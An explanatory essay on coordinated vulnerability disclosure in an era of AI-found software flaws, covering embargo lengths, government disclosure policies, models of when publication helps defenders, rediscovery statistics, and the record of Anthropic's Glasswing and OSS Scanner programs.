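For now, users of quickly patched software have longer before the details appear than they did under the old policy, but users of software from slow makers are worse off. If the current rule had applied since 2015, the 238 flaws that makers fixed during the grace period, about one in eight, would have become public before a patch existed, unless the makers had worked faster.

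Silvanovich attributes the change to AI. Attackers can now use a language model to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so she thinks withholding the details for another 30 days protects almost no one and creates a false sense of secrecy. Models have also made it more likely that someone else will find a flaw during the embargo. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year, which leaves little time to negotiate over each one.

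The makers that Project Zero consulted did not want an abrupt change. They warned that a very short deadline would make them handle Project Zero's reports before more serious ones from other people, and that a maker with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero is therefore shortening the period in stages. It can also still make exceptions, but by July 2025 it had extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases.

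Other finders are moving the same way. Anthropic, for example, will allow 30 days for serious flaws reported from January 2027. Valsorda goes further and doubts that private reports deserve special treatment at all. He argues that maintainers and attackers can both run a capable model, so the finder's insight is no longer scarce and keeping it secret protects much less than it did. The hard part now is telling which of the many possible flaws are real. Silvanovich agrees that secrecy is losing its value but thinks it still has some for now. How much it has depends on how often attackers find the same flaw during the embargo. Even if they did so half the time, a private report would give the maintainer a head start in the other half.

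### When many companies share a flaw

The image library's maintainer has to decide which makers of browsers and X-ray viewers to tell about the flaw before it is published. If he leaves one out, its customers will be unprotected when the flaw becomes public, but each one he adds makes a leak more likely. Project Zero normally declines to share its reports with third parties because it has seen leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. OpenAI's October 2026 plan for AI-found flaws leaves the choice to the maintainers, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026).

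Short embargoes make leaks less likely. Openwall's log shows that a flaw in the cloud software OpenStack stayed on the private list for just under seven days in January 2023, and a set of flaws in BIND, which helps computers find internet addresses, stayed there for just over a day. Embargoes this short work when the patch is nearly finished before the wider group hears of the flaw.

In 2022 CERT/CC published Vultron, a protocol that Allen Householder designed for cases with many participants. Each participant records whether it has received the report, judged it valid or invalid, accepted it for work, deferred it or closed it. Vultron separately tracks whether the participants have proposed an embargo, agreed to one, started to revise it or ended it.

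Another part of the model describes the state of the flaw. The maker learns of the flaw, a fix becomes ready, and users install it. These events happen in order, so there are four possible positions, including the one before the maker knows of the flaw. At each position, three other things may or may not be true: the public knows of the flaw, an exploit is public, and attacks have begun. That gives eight combinations for each position, or 32 states in all. In the example, the browser's maker may have a fix ready while the X-ray company is still checking the report. Vultron records their progress separately, so the browser's fix is less likely to be mistaken for the end of the case.

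The protocol also helps participants agree on how long to keep a flaw secret. If the finder proposes 45 days and the maker wants 90, they start with 45, because both accept secrecy for at least that long, and can negotiate an extension later. The embargo should end early if the flaw or an exploit becomes public or if attacks begin. But Vultron cannot force anyone to take part or keep the flaw secret.

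The most famous broken embargo concerned Meltdown and Spectre, two related weaknesses in processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them in advance. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its fast temporary memory. A malicious program could use those traces to read another program's passwords or other data.

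Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the problem to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and other researchers found it independently within months. A 90-day disclosure deadline would have expired on 30 August, but the repair required changes to operating systems, browsers and the processors' internal code. The companies eventually agreed to disclose the problem on 9 January 2018.

The Linux developers had to make part of the repair in public. Outsiders noticed the developers rushing through a large change that would slow down many computers. In late December, an AMD engineer wrote publicly that his company's chips did not need the change and hinted at the reason. The news site The Register worked out the story and reported it on 2 January. The companies published the next day, 216 days after Horn's report and six days earlier than planned.

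Losing those six days probably did less damage than the choice of whom to tell in advance. CERT/CC learned of the flaws when the public did, and at first advised people to replace their processors, but soon withdrew that advice. Smaller cloud companies and some operating-system projects had little or no warning. Even the large companies had not finished their fixes, and later that month Intel told customers to stop installing one of its updates because it was making computers restart.

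### What the US government does with flaws it finds

The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that in July 2026 the US government opened a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to help companies find and patch flaws with AI. The government also looks for flaws to use in spying and other hacking operations, and a flaw is useful for this only until it is patched. Officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide which flaws to reveal.

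Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how the U.S. government decides whether to disclose a zero-day. The agency that discovers it submits it to a review board with a recommendation to disclose or withhold. Within one business day, a secretariat informs the other agencies on the board, including intelligence agencies and departments concerned mainly with defence. They have five days to say how either choice would affect their work, and if they cannot agree, the board votes. If the board decides to disclose, the agency must do so within seven business days. If it decides to withhold, it reconsiders every year, or within a day of learning that criminals or foreign governments are using the flaw.

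The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosing a flaw unless the government has a demonstrable, overriding interest in using it. It appeared six months after the WannaCry attack, which showed the harm that withholding flaws can cause. The National Security Agency (NSA) had kept flaws in Microsoft software to itself until someone leaked them. Attackers then built them into malicious software that crippled computers in more than 150 countries, including computers at Britain's National Health Service (The Washington Times, 2017).

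Outsiders can't easily tell whether the process favours disclosure. The government has said that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. The only public figures are in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, which reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including 10 it had reconsidered from earlier years. The appendix does not give the number that the board chose to keep secret, and the intelligence agencies do not record how many of the 39 were patched. Flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement, or receives from a foreign government under certain agreements, do not go through the review.

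Apart from the duty to report to Congress, the process is policy rather than law, so a president can change it. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, and Jason Healey of Columbia University argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that the coming flood of AI-discovered flaws requires a different approach. The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill the Senate Intelligence Committee reported in May, has a section on reviewing security vulnerabilities in AI under the VEP.

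### Compulsory reports in the EU and China

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of connected hardware and software sold in the EU to report flaws to the authorities, but only those that attackers are already using. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a shift from mostly voluntary sharing to legal duties. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), the duty also applies to open-source stewards, which are organisations that support open-source projects, as far as they take part in developing the products.

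According to itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report on a flaw is due 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The rest of the law's security requirements apply from December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

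China's rule, in force since 1 September 2021, is much broader. A company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, even if nobody has exploited it. The rule also forbids sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker, which excludes coordinators such as CERT/CC. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a very serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program, to the American foundation responsible for it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

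If the researcher in the earlier example reported her flaw to a European manufacturer, the manufacturer would not have to tell the authorities unless someone was already using the flaw to attack its customers. A Chinese manufacturer would have to tell the ministry within two days, probably long before it had a patch.

Critics fear that compulsory reports give government hackers flaws to exploit. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the Chinese ministry that receives the reports shares them with organizations linked to the Ministry of State Security, which conducts hacking operations abroad. Microsoft had suggested in 2022 that the reporting rule probably contributed to a rise in zero-day attacks from China. Sharing the reports makes it easy for state hackers to use them, but we can't tell from a rise in attacks which ones began with a compulsory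 report.

Dozens of security experts raised a similar objection to the EU law in a 2023 open letter, warning that many agencies would gain access to a list of unpatched flaws that European governments could misuse and outsiders could steal. One reply is that the law covers only flaws that attackers are already using, and that an early warning can help other victims. The final text also lets a national team withhold a report from its counterparts in exceptional cases, and the European Commission adopted detailed conditions for doing so in December 2025. These provisions reduce the risk, but a flaw that one criminal group is using would still be valuable to a government that did not have it.

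Another reply is that governments with skilled hackers can find or buy plenty of flaws anyway, and AI makes finding them easier. This weakens the objection less than it seems to, because if Valsorda is right that knowledge of which flaws are real is now scarce, a government that receives manufacturers' confirmed reports gets that knowledge without having to check the flaws itself.

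## When does publishing a weakness help defenders more than attackers?

Coordinated disclosure normally ends with the finder publishing the flaw, and attackers can read about it as easily as defenders can. Many security specialists accept this because they believe there is no security through obscurity, meaning that a system that is safe only while nobody knows how it works will not stay safe for long. Military officers tend to believe the opposite, as in the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire tried to work out when each side is right.

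Swire asks how much a disclosure helps attackers, by pointing out something they would have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by teaching them how to fix a weakness or alerting more of them to it. The answers give four cases:

| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps defenders a lot | Open source | Information sharing |
| Helps defenders little | Public domain | Military and intelligence |

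An unpatched software flaw belongs under information sharing because the maintainer needs the details but attackers could use them, which is why the maintainer should be told first. Once most users have installed the patch, the flaw fits the open-source case, because the details are worth little to attackers but can still teach other programmers to avoid the mistake.

Secrecy works better for an army than for a software company, partly because the army's attackers get fewer attempts. Soldiers who walk into a hidden minefield rarely get a second try. A hacker can buy a popular program and attack it thousands of times at home, learning something from each failure, so secrets about its design don't last. Swire makes an exception for passwords and private keys, which should stay secret.

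An army can also warn only its own units and order them to act. The maintainer of the hypothetical image library can do neither, since he does not know which hospitals use his code. Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders more when many outsiders depend on a system and nobody can reach them privately or give them orders.

### Four conditions

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) extends this kind of analysis from software to scientific knowledge in general and lists about a dozen factors. Together with Swire's factors, these reduce to four conditions that someone could check before publishing. Publication tends to favour defenders if attackers would have learned of the weakness anyway, defenders can act on the news, a fix exists, and the fix spreads quickly.

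Whether attackers would have learned of a weakness anyway depends on their skill and on how freely they share what they know. Publication doesn't help attackers who could have found the weakness themselves or those who can't use the published information. It helps those in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. A capable AI model changes who falls in this zone. It can find the weakness for some attackers, who then no longer need the publication, and it enables others to use a publication they could not have used before.

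Researchers often defend publishing a risky paper by saying that another group would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should leave this argument out of the decision and ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. Otherwise, every group could justify publishing by pointing to the others.

Publishing a weakness helps defenders most when they did not already know about it. A large program has many hidden flaws, so a report of one of them is valuable. If a technology has a single obvious misuse, warning people about it adds little. Defenders also need enough people to work on a solution.

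Flaws in locks can be expensive to fix, and the fixes spread slowly. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from the key to one ordinary door. He acknowledged that the only simple and complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks by hand in every building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. If he had found a comparable flaw in a website, its operator could have protected every visitor by changing the code once.

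### Why software norms may not suit AI research

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but withheld the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. The company called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also drew on that field. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code, arguing that malicious people could build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 and released their version. One of them pointed out that software embargoes often last about a month, while OpenAI was delaying for several months.

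Shevlane and Dafoe object that these arguments assume a fix exists. Criminals who used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice. Nobody can patch that weakness, and few would want to. Warning the public that any text may be fake may also lead people to stop believing true reports.

The Grover team found that when they filtered the model's articles through a detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect. This weakens the common argument that publishing a model helps others build tools to detect its output. Even a good detector may be impractical, since catching the fake executive could have required someone to monitor ordinary telephone calls and put up with false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe add that the defenders are sometimes large technology companies with many AI researchers, who are better placed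 than most attackers to make the discovery themselves. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They weigh only the effect on security, so the other benefits of open science could still justify publication.

Shevlane and Dafoe's argument rests on examples rather than measurements, and it fits some cases involving the AI of 2026 better than others. A missing check that a model finds in an image library is an ordinary software flaw, so the usual reasons for telling the maintainer apply. A paper on how to train models to build exploits is closer to what worried them, because no patch removes the technique. They also somewhat overstate how easily software patches spread. Patches spread easily to browsers that update themselves, but not to a hospital X-ray viewer that updates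 once a year.

### What happens after publication

Supporters of full disclosure have long argued that publicity makes software vendors patch flaws faster. Ashish Arora and his colleagues tested this with records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, they estimate that disclosure makes a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor had a 1% chance of patching each flaw on any day, it would take about 69 days to patch half of them. At 2.5%, it would take about 27. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects were faster than closed-source vendors.

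The blog The Shape of Code (2016) replotted the 2001 to 2003 data that Arora's team had made public and found that the raw curves did not support the popular belief that publicity speeds up patching. Both this result and Arora's could be right. If finders tend to report the worst flaws privately, and software makers fix those flaws fastest, private reports will seem to get faster patches even though secrecy is not the cause.

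Publishing a working exploit differs from publishing a description of the flaw. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute analysed 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. They found that exploit code published before a patch gave criminals a head start and did not make companies fix the flaws any faster, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*.

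Full disclosure mostly affects the timing of attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on flaws published in full with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. After full disclosure, attacks came sooner and reached more of the potential targets, but their total number did not change. The difference was greater when people were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overstretched security staff. If so, full disclosure is most dangerous when reports surge, as they have because of AI.

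*Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) traces 312 randomly chosen flaws in Java software and finds that most makers released a fix before the flaws were announced. Installing the fix takes far longer. According to an official advisory quoted in Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024), attackers have the most success with a flaw in the two years after it becomes public. Of the four conditions, quick spread of the fix is the one software most often fails to meet.

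### Does finding flaws use them up?

Slow patching led the security researcher Eric Rescorla to a more radical doubt. If most users remain unprotected for months after publication, it might be better not to look for the flaw at all. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), compares the costs. Let C be the cost of the attacks that follow publication and S the cost of secret attacks, which happen only if an attacker finds the flaw first. If a defender finds the flaw and publishes it, society pays C. If the defender keeps quiet, society pays S + C, but only with probability p, the chance that an attacker finds the same flaw. Publication is therefore worthwhile only if

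p × (S + C) > C.

If p is 50%, publication is worthwhile only if secret attacks do more harm than public ones. If p is 10%, secret attacks must do more than nine times as much harm.

To estimate p, the chance that someone else will find the same flaw, Rescorla asked whether programs run out of flaws. Two people searching a program will probably find the same flaws if few are left, but they seldom will if the supply is practically endless. He used a US government database to study how fast people found flaws in particular versions of Windows, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux. He could not show that discoveries became rarer with age in any of the four. When he pooled 1,391 flaws from many programs, using a method he knew exaggerated any decline, he got a half-life of roughly two and a half years, but he could not rule out that there was no decline at all.

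Rescorla also considered the case in which attackers eventually find every flaw. Publication then only makes the harm happen sooner, and most people would rather suffer a given harm later than now. He calculated that if future harm is discounted by 3% a year, discovery by an attacker would have to be about 12% more harmful than discovery by a defender before publication was worthwhile. At a discount rate of 12% a year, the figure was 52%. He doubted that the difference was that large, partly because attackers' secrets reportedly leak within about a month.

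Rescorla's model leaves out the pressure that publicity puts on makers, for which he saw no good evidence. Arora's later result provides some. Rescorla also warned that his data were poor, and he limited his conclusion to routine reports of familiar kinds of flaw. He thought research into new kinds, or into finding flaws automatically, might well be worthwhile. He advised moving some effort from finding flaws to recovering from attacks and installing patches faster. Automatic updates reduce C, which makes publication more attractive.

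### How often two people find the same flaw

In 2017 two research teams published better data on rediscovery, and their results were far apart. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, obtained records of 207 exploits covering 2002 to 2016. The records came from a private group of hackers whose stock Ablon and Bogart believed resembled a government's. To measure overlap, they divided the period into intervals, counted how many of the hackers' secret flaws had become public by the end of each one, and removed those flaws before counting the next interval. With one-year intervals, the median share of secret flaws that became public was 5.7%.

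*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 flaws from the software makers' own records for Chrome, Android, Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL. Nearly all were of high or critical severity. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws had been reported by at least two separate parties.

| | Flaws | Found again within about three months | Found again within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's private group | 207 | 0.87% | 5.7% |
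| Chrome | 1,798 | 9.5% | 10.2% |
| Android | 352 | 20.2% | 21.9% |

The studies looked at different kinds of flaw. RAND's hackers wanted flaws that would stay secret and give access to a target, whereas people often report flaws to Google that several others are about to find with similar tools. RAND's own explanation, as reported by Threatpost, is that private and public hunters use varied methods and look for different things. The studies also defined rediscovery differently. RAND counted a flaw as rediscovered only if it became public, while Herr and his colleagues counted any second report to the maker.

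RAND's method of counting also lowers its figure. The group kept adding flaws during each interval, so some had been in its stock for only a few weeks when RAND counted them. A survival analysis of the same data, which corrects for this, estimates that a quarter of the flaws became public in one way or another within 18 months of discovery. That corresponds to a rate of about 19% a year, close to the Android figure.

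Neither study measures how often attackers find flaws that defenders are keeping secret, which is what matters for an embargo. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that RAND's study can miss these cases because a flaw can reach an adversary without ever becoming public. The Harvard figures miss them too, because criminals don't report flaws to Google. However, many of the second finders in those figures were honest researchers whose discoveries harmed nobody. Records can also be incomplete. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL credited only one of them and the data set does not count it as a rediscovery.

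The low rate of overlap in Ablon's data supports Rescorla's view that rediscovery is unlikely. But the average exploit in the collection lasted 6.9 years before becoming public, so a careful attacker can keep an exploit secret for much longer than a month, and secret attacks may do more harm than he assumed.

Both data sets end by 2017, before language models could search code for flaws. If many people now use the same few models to search the same programs, they will probably find the same flaws more often. Project Zero believes this is already happening.

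### How long should an embargo last?

A simple model shows how much depends on the rate of rediscovery. Suppose an attacker has the same small chance of finding a flaw on every day that it stays secret. If the rate is r per year and the embargo lasts T years, the chance that the attacker finds the flaw before the embargo ends is

1 − exp(−rT).

Rescorla uses the same formula. The table applies it to RAND's annual figure and to a rate twenty times higher, which is purely hypothetical:

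| Rate of rediscovery | 30-day embargo | 60-day embargo | 90-day embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Twenty times higher | 9% | 17% | 25% |

At RAND's rate, an attacker would find about one flaw in 70 during a 90-day embargo, so a shorter deadline would help little. At the higher rate, the attacker would find one in four. The higher rate is plausible because Android's three-month figure implies a rate about sixteen times RAND's, although honest researchers made many of those discoveries.

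A flaw is more likely to be rediscovered soon after it is first found than later. In Chrome, 6.9% of flaws were found again within one month and 9.5% within three. Cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 would therefore have avoided only about a quarter of the rediscoveries, while the formula, which assumes the same chance every day, predicts nearly two thirds. People often find the same flaw at almost the same time, so many rediscoveries happen before even a short embargo ends.

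A shorter embargo also leaves more users without the patch when the details appear. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the X-ray viewer. Its maker releases a patch 20 days after the report, and every 30 days after that, half of the remaining unpatched hospitals install it. If the finder publishes the details on day 30, 794 hospitals are unprotected. If the finder waits until day 90, 198 are, so the delay protects 596 hospitals from attackers who learn of the flaw from the published details.

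Waiting also gives attackers another 60 days to find the flaw themselves. Even at the higher rate, the chance that they first find it in that time is about 16%, and no more than 794 hospitals would then be unprotected. On average, that puts at most about 120 hospitals at risk of a secret attack, or about seven at RAND's rate. Under these assumptions, the longer embargo is better unless a secret attack does roughly five times as much damage to each hospital as one that follows publication. A secret attack might do more damage, since nobody is watching for it and the attacker can pick the most valuable targets first.

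The result also depends on how the maker responds to the deadline. If the patch takes 45 days whatever the finder does, publishing on day 30 leaves all 1,000 hospitals with nothing to install for 15 days. But if a 30-day deadline leads the maker to release the patch on day 20 instead of day 80, 750 hospitals will have installed it by day 80.

The model treats all flaws alike, but some only crash a program, while others give an attacker control of the whole computer. Figures that the security firm Bugcrowd gave to Herr and colleagues suggest that the most severe flaws are the least likely to be found more than once: 16.9% of those in the top category were, against 28.1% in the next. In the model, attackers can also use a flaw as soon as they find it. In practice they must first build an exploit, a step that AI shortens too. RAND's expert hackers built more than 70% of their exploits within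 a month, but a less skilled group might have needed longer or failed.

The most important omission is that the patch itself can reveal the flaw. If it does so on day 20, the 596 hospitals are in danger from that day, and withholding the details until day 90 barely protects them. The deadline then matters mainly because the maker may release the patch sooner to meet it.

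## Can repair keep pace when AI finds the flaws?

A deadline can speed up a patch only if the people writing it have time to spare. In 2026, AI systems found flaws much faster than maintainers could repair them. The most detailed public record comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. About 50 partners used Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws, while Anthropic used it to search open-source code and reported the results to the maintainers. Outsiders can follow only the open-source work in any detail.

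### From 23,019 candidates to 75 patches

By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and produced 23,019 candidates, which are possible vulnerabilities that nobody has checked yet. It rated 6,202 of them high or critical. The numbers shrank at each later stage:

| Stage, May 2026 | High or critical flaws |
|---|---|
| The model finds a candidate | 6,202 |
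| People check it | 1,752 |
| They confirm that it is real | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| They confirm that it is high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| Anthropic reports it to the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers patch it | 75 |

Anthropic sent 175 of the 530 reports without checking them first, because maintainers had asked for them, so not all 530 came from the 1,094 confirmed flaws.

The number of candidate flaws fell most at the first check, which people do. One of six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic itself, reproduces the flaw and reassesses its severity. Someone then looks for an existing fix and writes a report for the maintainers. In May, 4,450 candidates rated serious were still unchecked. The checks were worthwhile because they removed 165 false alarms and showed that another 493 flaws were real but less serious than the model had rated them.

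Anthropic had also confirmed 827 serious flaws that it had not yet reported. It could not send them all at once because some maintainers had asked it to slow down. They needed more time to design patches and were already dealing with a mass of poor AI-generated reports from other people. A report is little use to a maintainer who cannot get to it, and under coordinated disclosure it also starts a countdown to publication.

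Maintainers had patched only 14% of the 530 reported flaws. Anthropic pointed out that many reports were less than 90 days old and that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, but it also admitted that it was adding work to an already overloaded system. It put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That average presumably covers only flaws already patched, so it probably understates how long repair takes.

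Less serious flaws were patched less often. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gave same-day totals of 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches across all severities. Subtracting the serious flaws leaves 1,066 reports and 22 patches, a patch rate of about 2%. Maintainers were apparently fixing the worst flaws first, which is sensible when they can't fix everything.

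On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) has since updated these totals:

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled to 4,458. Some of these might never need a patch, because 3,225 of the reports went out without an independent check and may include false alarms.

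### The dispute over 217 fixes

A week after that update, the security firm VulnCheck published a much harsher assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the researcher Patrick Garrity. It compares the 37,966 findings with 217 fixes. Garrity also counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. He wrote that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes since early September.

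Both the 217 and the 629 date from 2 November. Garrity took the 217 from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of the company's findings. Anthropic registers a coded fingerprint of each finding there before it reveals the details, so that outsiders can later check that nobody has changed the record. The dashboard's 629 covers every reported flaw for which Anthropic knows the maintainers have released a fix. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, an article on a small German AI site, described the 217 as the part of the 629 that the ledger lists as fixed. The ledger may lag behind because Anthropic updates it in occasional batches and reveals a flaw's details only when its disclosure window closes.

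The trend also depends on the source. Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that in September the dashboard gave 421 patches and the ledger 202. By November the dashboard's figure had risen by 208 and the ledger's by 15. The dashboard's figures show that repair continued at more than 20 patches a week rather than stalling. Garrity has also tracked 442 CVE numbers for flaws credited to Anthropic, which also suggests that the ledger's total of 217 is too low.

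Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. Duplicates jumped from two to more than 1,600 because the company had found many of them among its reports and stopped counting them. Garrity read the jump as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic held them back, but the definition doesn't support that reading. The duplicates are still embarrassing for Anthropic, because some maintainers must have received the same bug from it more than once.

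Other evidence better supports Garrity's worry. In September he found 18 flaws listed in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Earlier, VulnCheck had described an OpenSSL flaw for which another firm, AISLE, supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report arrived.

He also doubted Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings were real. That figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, about one in six. It also includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the code. The rate is therefore a fair measure of how seldom the model reports a nonexistent bug, but it overstates the share of reports that maintainers will find useful. Severity ratings have a similar problem. Where the ledger gave both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws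 high or critical, while maintainers put only 51.3% in those categories. Anthropic replies that projects have their own rules for severity and that the model rates flaws without that information.

Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 credited flaws. Garrity took this as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, and it may be, but the number could also be low because private reporting worked.

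VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and Cornelißen notes that its audit ends with an advertisement for its products. He has an interest too, since he runs his own AI search for flaws. He says that he checks every finding before reporting it and that maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of his 120 reports. Anthropic had not answered questions about the audit when *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covered it. But even on Anthropic's own figures, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported, so VulnCheck's main point still holds after the correction.

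### Companies that repair their own code

Repair went much faster where the people who found a flaw also owned the code. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a product companies use to scan their own code, customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using the publicly available Opus 4.7. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them.

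The comparison is rough because Anthropic did not say how many companies were involved or how severe the flaws they fixed were. Anthropic also has a product to sell, but its explanation is plausible. A company that scans its own code can hand the result to an engineer who knows that code and is paid to work on it. It can also skip coordinated disclosure, which open-source maintainers, who are often unpaid, have to go through before starting on a patch.

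This suggests that writing the patch is seldom the slowest step. Too few people know the code well enough to judge a report and have the time to do it. In August, Anthropic put $35 million of credits into a Defender Advantage Fund for open-source security. TNW (2026) reports that its grants will fund patches for live vulnerabilities, automated scanning and repair, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack. Credits pay for the use of Anthropic's models, so they will help most with work that a model can do and less with the time a maintainer spends deciding whether the model is right.

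### Reports that nobody has checked

Anthropic then let maintainers skip the outside check. In October it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly searches a project's code with the company's strongest models and e-mails the findings to the maintainers. Each report explains how to trigger the bug and, where possible, suggests a patch. Maintainers have to apply, and can pause the reports or leave at any time. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company introduced this option because its models had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws in six months, and people had managed to review about 6,000.

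The early evidence on the quality of Anthropic's reports was good. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that professional security testers examined 97 high or critical findings from an early version of the scanner. They judged 85 fit to report under Anthropic's normal rules, 11 real but already known, and one wrong. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL said AI reports had been "appalling" 18 months earlier, but Anthropic's were now as good as those from people and sometimes better. He particularly liked reports with a working exploit, which an engineer can verify at once.

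The test did not cover findings of low or medium severity, which are often the most tedious to sort through. The maintainers of curl soon received a batch of them. curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, and a great deal of other software depends on it. On 5 November OSS Scanner sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one e-mail. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, gives the maintainers' verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026):

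| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The report in the last row had the matter backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

VulnCheck's audit used an interim count, in which curl had decided that 19 of 34 reports were not vulnerabilities. The final count was less favourable to Anthropic, with 40 of 45 rejected. But 41 of the 45 identified a real problem, so most were accurate apart from being labelled as vulnerabilities. The label matters because a vulnerability needs a CVE number and a security advisory, and users then have to act on it. curl had also recently tightened its criteria for calling something a vulnerability, which accounts for part of the difference.

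The reports still created a lot of work. Some suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to read an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open after about two weeks. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

Leaving would be risky, however, because a project that ignores the scanner to save time may miss an important report. In September Anthropic had used the same scanner to find one of the worst flaws in curl for years, which Stenberg explains in posts gathered in daniel.haxx.se's *Tag Archives*. When curl uploaded a file to a malicious server, it could keep using memory it had already released. The server could fill that memory with its own data and, in rare circumstances, make the victim's computer run its code. Stenberg thought a crash much more likely than a successful attack,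 but curl had published only two other high-severity flaws since 2021.

Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, objects that the service helps those who need it least. According to Anthropic's official guide, also titled *OSS Scanner*, the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. A library that two people maintain in the evenings will still have to wait for someone to check its findings. Cornelißen also worries that Anthropic sets no deadline for findings that nobody has checked. This is fair to the maintainers, but a serious flaw can go unread among other reports, with nobody following up.

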